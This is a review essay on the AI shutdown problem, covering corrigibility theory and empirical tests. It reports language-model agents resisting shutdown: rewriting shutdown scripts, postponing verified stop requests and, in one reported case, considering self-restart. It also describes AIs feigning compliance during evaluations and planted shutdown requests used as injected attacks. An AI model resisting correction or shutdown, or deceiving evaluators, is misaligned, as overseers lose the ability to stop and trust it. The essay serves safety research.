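In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. The AI would do useful work because people would let it shut down in return. If it became capable enough to escape its restrictions, it would switch itself off. This reverses Omohundro's argument, since self-preservation is of little use to an agent whose goal is to be shut down.

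Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out such an agent, because it might behave badly to get people to shut it down. Thornley and colleagues add that it might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to make a harmless shutdown the easiest kind for an AI to achieve. He imagines an AI inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Just outside the inner sandbox is a simple button that shuts the AI down. The AI's main goal is to reach the button and press it, quickly and without affecting much else. If it cannot, its second goal is to help people through a limited channel such as text messages.

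Any dangerous ability should give the AI a way out of the inner sandbox. If the designers fear unrestricted internet access, for example, they can create a public website that releases the AI or shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating someone. The AI would then reach its button before it could do much harm, and it would shut down at a level of ability the designers had chosen.

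Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI, and lists what it assumes:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before building a dangerous AI, people test one whose abilities lie between those two levels.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger ones.

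Suppose a single scale measured ability, and an AI could escape at 6 and became dangerous at 8. An AI tested at 7 would shut itself down and so warn its developers, but they would get no warning if they went straight from 5 to 9. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and uses the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. The fourth may be the hardest to rely on, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

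The plan could fail in other ways. An AI that learned in training to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary goal. An AI that could not escape for years might become essential to people and then suddenly switch itself off. It might also help similar AIs shut down, hoping they would do the same for it. Conitzer therefore recommends using the method only alongside other safeguards. The objection about deliberate bad behaviour still applies to an AI too weak to escape but able to alarm its operators, unless honest work is a more reliable way for it to get shut down.

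### Which preference would be easiest to train?

Developers would have to train agents to have the preferences that all these proposals describe. Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to manipulating the shutdown button also apply to Nayebi's first utility. In Nayebi's model, the agent either waits or does not, but a real agent could escape human control in many ways that developers never labelled as failures to wait during training. Conitzer has a similar worry about his own proposal, that an AI might appear to want shutdown during evaluations and pursue something else afterwards.

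Thornley and colleagues argue that POST would be easier to train. Developers can observe how long a trajectory lasts, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, and the condition is simple enough that an agent might apply it correctly in new situations. They acknowledge that POST would be a poor second line of defence if it proved as hard to train as good values. The language model results give their argument some support, since training on certain outcomes changed how both models chose between uncertain ones. But Llama generalised too broadly from its training, and neither model completely stopped paying to influence shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test the argument directly by comparing how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to situations unlike those in training.

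## Do the models describe the AI systems that exist now?

Companies now use language models as agents that write software and run commands on computers, so researchers can test how real systems respond when asked to stop. Whether the formal models apply also depends on whether these systems have the stable preferences and explicit beliefs that the proofs assume.

### Do current agents stop when asked?

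*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-authored, reports one of the newest tests. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off partway and inserted a shutdown request. A model then had to respond as if the work were its own. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether its trusted operator sent the request.

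They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in existing software, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks for an agent typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions with real developers. They tried six wordings of the stop request at each of ten points in a task, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

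In an earlier version, the models had no trusted operator and no signature to check. The results for Terminal-Bench were as follows.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
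| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column comes from trials in which Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in the files and data the agent was reading, as an attacker might. The agent should ignore such a request and carry on. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones when it could not check them. Gemini stopped for nearly all the genuine requests and most of the planted ones. A failure to stop may therefore reflect caution about forgery as well as reluctance to be shut down.

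Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, in 61% of the failures, the model had already confirmed that the signature was genuine. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Some failures look like clumsiness. In 18.5% of the annotated SWE-chat cases, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in about half of the failures, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

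Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.94 for both benchmarks. It was 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to transcripts of real use.

### Tests in which the agent can disable the switch

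In these trials the shutdown request has already arrived, so an agent that would have talked its operator out of sending one still counts as fully compliant. Other tests let the agent tamper with the shutdown mechanism, and some have found much higher rates of resistance.

DeepSeek commissioned one such test of its V4 Pro model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment was independent in that DeepSeek had agreed the fee in advance and could not revise the findings. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails. These were scripted tests, not live use. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described tests by a Chinese AI-safety group in which DeepSeek's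 latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from real use. An internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance, and it considered setting up an outside job to restart itself. It dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. It then asked for a missing access key and used it to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but thought that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse.

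The most detailed study of tampering is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models from 2025 and earlier. As Thorstad describes it, each model had to solve a list of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

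Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions to comply with shutdown. A simple instruction reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues also found, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, that most models resisted shutdown more when the shutdown instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions and might expect models to treat it as more authoritative. *The Law of Stop* also notes that text in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the surrounding program acts on it. In the off-switch game, the robot's first move decides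 whether the human can use the switch, but a language model has that power only if the program running it has given it the necessary permissions.

### Were the models resisting or confused?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on three leading models. They told the models that shutdown had priority and that they could allow it by continuing to ask for the next task. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared completely. It was also absent when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

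This is evidence that the models evaded shutdown because it was unclear which of two instructions took priority, rather than because they had a strong wish to survive. But an agent can resist shutdown without such a wish. Omohundro's chess robot resists because it can't win games once it is switched off, and a model that evades shutdown to finish a list of maths problems may be doing so for the same reason. The results with clearer instructions show that these models put following orders ahead of finishing the list. They don't show what an agent would do if nobody had written the right instruction for its situation, or if its goal came from its training rather than its prompt.

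Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating Schlatter and colleagues' results as strong evidence that people would struggle to shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe:

1. The models were not doing anything that would cause significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models.
4. Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in later tests.

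The third reason holds only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times in ten. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because they had been told to do a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Newer results have also weakened the second and third reasons. Biyani and colleagues found some failures to stop in all three of their collections and in every model they tested, though usually at low rates. The first reason still holds, because the tasks in their study were ordinary software work.

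### Do language models have stable preferences?

Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow rules such as maximising expected utility. But he notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A transformer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.

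Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure has the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of choice. If a model must answer A or B, and gives them scores u_A and u_B, it picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where τ is a setting called temperature. This is the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a noisily rational human, with the gap between the scores in place of U and τ in place of β. If the gap is 2 and the temperature is 1, the model picks A about 88% of the time. But the formula holds for any scores, including scores that change when someone rewords the question. Only experiments can show whether they behave like a stable utility.

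Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. However, moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The effect was visible only when two options were nearly equal, so for simple choices like these the models came close to satisfying Thornley's Option Set Independence.

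Their test of completeness has little bearing on Thornley's proposal, because it measures whether the model answers with one of the options offered. A model could do that every time and still have preferential gaps.

Moral choices were less consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across four kinds of question, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the models' inconsistencies. A mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better.

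All three of Thornley's theorems assume Transitivity, so they do not cover a model with circular preferences. This gap offers designers little reassurance, because Thornley could not see how intransitive preferences would stop an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. If an agent's choices come from several preference rankings, it might leave the button alone in one run and disable it in the next.

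Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested preferences about shutdown more directly. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points, but picking 3 would bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. Another version offered free time for picking 2. In 54% of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, there was no detectable trade-off between points and severity, and only 10% showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. But a model that always picked 3 because it put no value on staying switched on would also show no trade-off, even though its preferences were coherent.

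Language models may fit expected utility better as they grow. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the value a model places on a gamble is closer to the average value of the possible outcomes in larger models than in smaller ones.

### Do they have beliefs about what people want?

In the off-switch game, the robot also needs a probability distribution over human values and must update it correctly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models act as if they have beliefs. Each model answered 16 questions about the same case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet on the result. For the most capable models, a single number for the model's degree of belief could predict most of its answers. The study tested only beliefs about facts, so it did not cover beliefs about human values.

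Other work has found flaws in how models handle probabilities. If Alice is travelling either for work or for pleasure, the chance that she will like a hotel must equal the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on this rule and found that their adherence to it varied about 4.5-fold. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models update their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, but less well as an interaction goes on. Neth's doubts about whether an agent would update correctly therefore apply to current systems.

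Developers can add explicit beliefs to a language model from outside. *Value of Information* (2026) has a language model write down probabilities for the different things a user might want. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the model imagines the user's possible answers and estimates the probabilities again for each answer. This is close to Rob deciding whether to consult Alice, except that the model re-estimates its beliefs instead of calculating them by a fixed rule. *Position* (2026) argues that designers should put the beliefs about utilities in a separate layer that controls the language model, because a model's own updating does not generally follow the rules of probability.

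An agent with such a layer must still act for the user. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that language models tend to use their own preferences instead of the ones a user specifies. They may also be too sure of what a user wants. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models were given preferences that did not determine how to rank some bundles of goods, and the models almost always ranked those bundles anyway. An agent that overlooks such gaps has less reason to ask the user. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that in practice agents usually have settled goals, and that the uncertain agent of the off-switch game is the exception.

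### What would each formal model predict?

| Formal model | After a request to stop | When the agent can disable its switch |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | It stops if the request is good enough evidence that continuing would be bad for the user | It leaves the switch alone on the same condition |
| Utility indifference | It stops | It gives up nothing to disable the switch or to protect it |
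| First Theorem (Thornley) | The theorem assumes that it stops | It disables the switch if it would rather continue and interfering changes only the chance of shutdown |
| Shutdown after a request (Thorstad) | It stops if it cares enough about what people want | It leaves the switch alone if it cares enough about the request |

Some of Biyani and colleagues' results fit the off-switch game. A verified request is better evidence of what the operator wants, and most models stopped more reliably when they could verify the request. When they could, they failed least often if the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which removes the reason to finish it. But when they couldn't, they failed least often if the message cited an emergency and gave no other reason. An agent that had only learned to follow authorised instructions would also respond better to verified requests,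 even if it had no beliefs about human values.

Schlatter and colleagues' first result fits the First Theorem and the off-switch game equally well. Under the First Theorem, an agent with the goal of finishing its problems prefers not to be shut down. In the off-switch game, a robot working for the user would also have reason to get round the shutdown script, because the user asked for answers and a script that runs at a fixed point gives no evidence about whether those answers have become harmful. Rob would get round a faulty phone that sent random refusals for the same reason. When the instructions give shutdown priority, neither formal model has to predict resistance, because the instruction may have changed what the agent prefers or what it believes the user wants. Utility indifference makes predictions only about agents with the correction built in.

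Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and varying what the shutdown reveals. In one version, a random timer would trigger it. In the other, a reviewer who had found the agent's work harmful would. An agent like Rob would disable the timer but not the reviewer's switch. An agent with a fixed goal of finishing the task would disable both if doing so didn't set back the task. An agent with utility indifference would not give up any of its work to disable either.

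## How did machine learning researchers and philosophers receive each result?

Computer scientists have mostly extended the off-switch game, changing one assumption at a time. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, took a list of requirements from the 2015 paper and kept looking for a design that met them. Thornley wrote his theorems for philosophers, then helped test his proposed solution in machine learning experiments.

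### The off-switch game

In 2015, Soares and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game at an AAAI workshop in February 2017, but later that year they also published it in the main track of IJCAI, another large AI conference.

Russell then brought the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). His line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" comes from an article he wrote for *Scientific American* in 2016. The off-switch paper repeats it, and Thornley quoted it from *Human Compatible* in 2024. Neth took his hotel example from the same book.

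Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their game easy to extend by listing what could be added: a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, a second human, a penalty for disabling the switch, longer sequences of decisions, and robots with wrong models. Carey and Milli's group both studied wrong models in 2017. That same year, Wängberg's group published *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, which dropped two assumptions they considered unrealistic: that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human mistakes follow one particular formula.

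In 2025, Garber and colleagues presented a version of the game in which the human lacks some of the robot's information at the main AAAI conference. Benavoli and colleagues presented their version at a symposium on imprecise probabilities that year, and Neth published his objections in *Philosophical Studies*. All three papers found conditions under which the robot would not defer, so much of the game's influence has come from people testing the limits of its main theorem.

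Nalisnick taught the game in *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture at the University of Amsterdam, alongside utility indifference and Carey and Everitt's work, as three models of one problem. Nalisnick noted that designers may find it hard to guarantee that a robot will carry out the action it showed to the human. In the game it always does, but a real robot could propose one hotel and book another. Nalisnick also listed two limitations of utility indifference. It needs a human who always inspects the agent's first decision, and designers may want the agent to be aware that the human can switch it off.

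### The 2015 paper

The most successful part of the 2015 paper was its vocabulary. Yudkowsky had the idea of corrigibility and asked for help naming it, and Robert Miles suggested "corrigible" in a Facebook thread in May 2014. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues soon used the term for agents that let people switch them off, which is only part of the original definition. By 2018 the *AGI Safety Literature Review* listed corrigibility among the problems shared by several institutions' research agendas. It listed a related problem, that an agent might create other agents that miss the shutdown command, among those that had received less attention.

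The meaning of "corrigibility" changed as the word spread. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it in "the broadest possible sense", which included actively helping people to stay in control. In 2020 Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, proposed a narrower definition, that the AI lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. Holtman eventually avoided the word in technical papers where possible.

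The paper's own design had less success. In their abstract, Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open". Holtman later wrote that the paper's main historical contribution was to define criteria for corrigibility, and that it then described a failed attempt to meet them. Later work fits this description, since Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi all started from requirements like the 2015 paper's but proposed different designs. Carey and Everitt defined a variant of corrigibility in a 2023 paper at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI.

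Proposed solutions met scepticism on alignment researchers' forums. Holtman wrote in his paper that his design added corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the paper, said he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Turner, who had read about six pages, raised two objections that were more specific.

Turner first objected that formal indifference misses much of what matters about corrigibility. A corrigible agent would not try to influence its shutdown button, but Turner doubted that designers could make an agent reliably corrigible by specifying what it should be indifferent to. Turner wanted an agent that deferred to people because it understood that its own motives might be flawed in ways it could not fix. Turner thought assistance games had helped researchers understand the problem but did not produce such an agent either.

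The second objection was that nobody knows how to pick out a particular event reliably in an advanced agent's model of the world. Holtman replied that engineers already build systems that reliably recognise simple signals such as stop buttons, and that testing can establish this reliability even for learned models, as long as the system stays in the kind of situation it was tested in. He accused his critics of expecting a "utopian" guarantee. Turner asked how designers could make an agent that receives only a 0 or 1 from its button distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Turner added that people might not survive testing an advanced AI, and could not keep the world within the tested conditions.

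Turner's example of a rock falling on the button would cause more trouble in the off-switch game than under utility indifference. An indifferent agent shuts down no matter what pressed the button, but a falling rock gives a robot in the off-switch game no evidence of what the human wants.

Yudkowsky has raised a similar objection to assistance games. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell rejected the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. He said this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky agreed that people can train AIs to pursue simple goals in artificial environments such as board games. But he said that although they could train an AI to produce a certain webcam image of paperclips, they did not know how to make it care about the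 actual paperclips in front of the camera. Both objections concern whether anyone could build the agent that the proofs describe, not whether the proofs are correct.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's work began as an entry to AI Alignment Awards, a contest for work on corrigibility and on AI systems that learn the wrong goal. In 2023 the contest received 118 submissions and gave Thornley $16,000, its largest prize. His entry contained two theorems and an early version of his proposal to train agents with preferential gaps. Nate Soares, a judge and the first author on the 2015 paper, praised Thornley for breaking the shutdown problem into finer assumptions and arguing coherently about which ones designers could weaken. He also thought the entry should have been much more concise and should have said more about what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of expected utility.

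Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 in the same contest for another impossibility result. It concerns two conditions that designers might want an agent to meet if it is supposed to be indifferent to shutdown:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action has a higher expected utility than another given shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers it.

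Snyder proved that no general method can produce agents that meet both conditions without circular preferences. Four actions are enough to show why.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Under the first condition, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. Under the second, it prefers B to C and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. An agent with utility indifference avoids the cycle by violating the first condition. It values each action at the utility it expects if nobody shuts it down, so it likes D best, even though D is worth only 2 on average. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button makes the same mistake. Soares expected Snyder's result to be a useful test for new proposals, because the designers of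 each one would have to say which condition they were giving up and why.

*Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's paper, now with three theorems, in April 2024. He wrote that the shutdown problem was more engineering than philosophy, but that philosophers and decision theorists should work on it because it was important and interesting, and because they were used to stating conditions on preferences and proving what follows from them. He thought they could work with machine learning engineers on how to train agents to meet those conditions. He called this field "constructive decision theory". Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational person would, whereas Thornley wanted them to study how artificial agents should behave and how to create agents that do.

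Thorstad has given the most detailed philosophical reply. He examines two of the most prominent formal arguments that AI systems would be hard to shut down: Thornley's First Theorem and a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to behave optimally in training. Most of these functions can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad rejects the assumption because AI systems learn general concepts. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

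Thorstad and Thornley partly disagree about what the theorems are for. Thorstad distinguishes between papers that use the shutdown problem as evidence of existential risk and papers that try to solve the problem. His objections to the First Theorem concern its use as evidence of risk, while Thornley presents his theorems mainly as a guide to finding a solution. An agent designer could accept all of Thorstad's objections and still find Thornley's checklist useful.

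Thornley's suggestion that philosophers work with engineers has led to experiments. He and his colleagues published the DReST training method in 2024, and by 2026 Cullen and colleagues had used it to train neural networks and language models.

### How the papers cite one another

The people behind the three approaches knew one another's work. Hadfield-Menell gave a talk, *The Off Switch*, whose slides are on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of the 2015 authors worked. Carey, who has criticised both utility indifference and assistance games, recommended his UAI paper to forum readers in a comment on the contest results.

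Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem of 2015. They say that the earlier approach could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They emphasise that their own robot is designed to allow for error in its estimate of utility. They do not mention that an indifferent agent may build successors that ignore the button, or press its own button after bad luck, so their paper alone gives too favourable an impression of utility indifference.

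Thornley mentions the off-switch game only briefly. He describes his theorems as more general than others in the literature on the shutdown problem, and lists twelve earlier papers in a footnote, including the one on the off-switch game. In another footnote he compares his theorems with those of Soares and colleagues, which cover only expected utility maximisers. His claim to greater generality is fair in that case, but his First Theorem does not generalise the off-switch game's theorem about deference, because it does not cover a robot that learns what the human wants from the button press.

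### Why did the results take different routes?

Differences in venue probably explain little about how each result was received. Both early papers appeared at AAAI workshops, and work on indifference could get into machine learning conferences. UAI accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents in 2016, a year after the workshop paper Armstrong co-wrote.

The off-switch game benefited from its positive result, which Russell could present as the basis for a new way of building AI. But negative results were also well received. Thornley and Snyder won the two largest prizes for work on corrigibility, both for impossibility theorems, and many of the papers that extend the off-switch game describe cases where deference fails.

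The authors' standing may have mattered more. Russell had co-written a widely used AI textbook. As Filan notes, Hadfield-Menell's three co-authors were also his doctoral advisers at Berkeley, and he later took a post at MIT. Standing may also have affected who received credit. *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell on the website of Schmidt Sciences, which also funds Russell, says the 2017 paper proved a long-standing hypothesis that an AI focused on its task would tend to disable its off switch. Soares and colleagues had proved a version of this two years earlier, for agents that receive too small a reward for shutting down.

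The best-supported explanation is that machine learning researchers took up results they could adapt or use to train agents. The off-switch game was a small model that used familiar game theory, so anyone could replace one of its assumptions and solve it again. Armstrong's and Thornley's work followed the same pattern. Armstrong's work on indifference reached a main conference when he and Orseau applied a related idea to standard learning algorithms. Thornley's theorems describe agents that have finished training, but his proposal became a machine learning topic once he and his colleagues had a reward function and simple environments to test it in. However, Armstrong and Thornley also gained co-authors with machine learning experience, which could also explain the change.

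Many extensions of the off-switch game appeared in 2025, eight years after the original. By then companies were selling AI agents that could run commands on their users' computers. Garber and colleagues' example of an assistant deciding whether to run code without asking would have seemed much less urgent in 2017.
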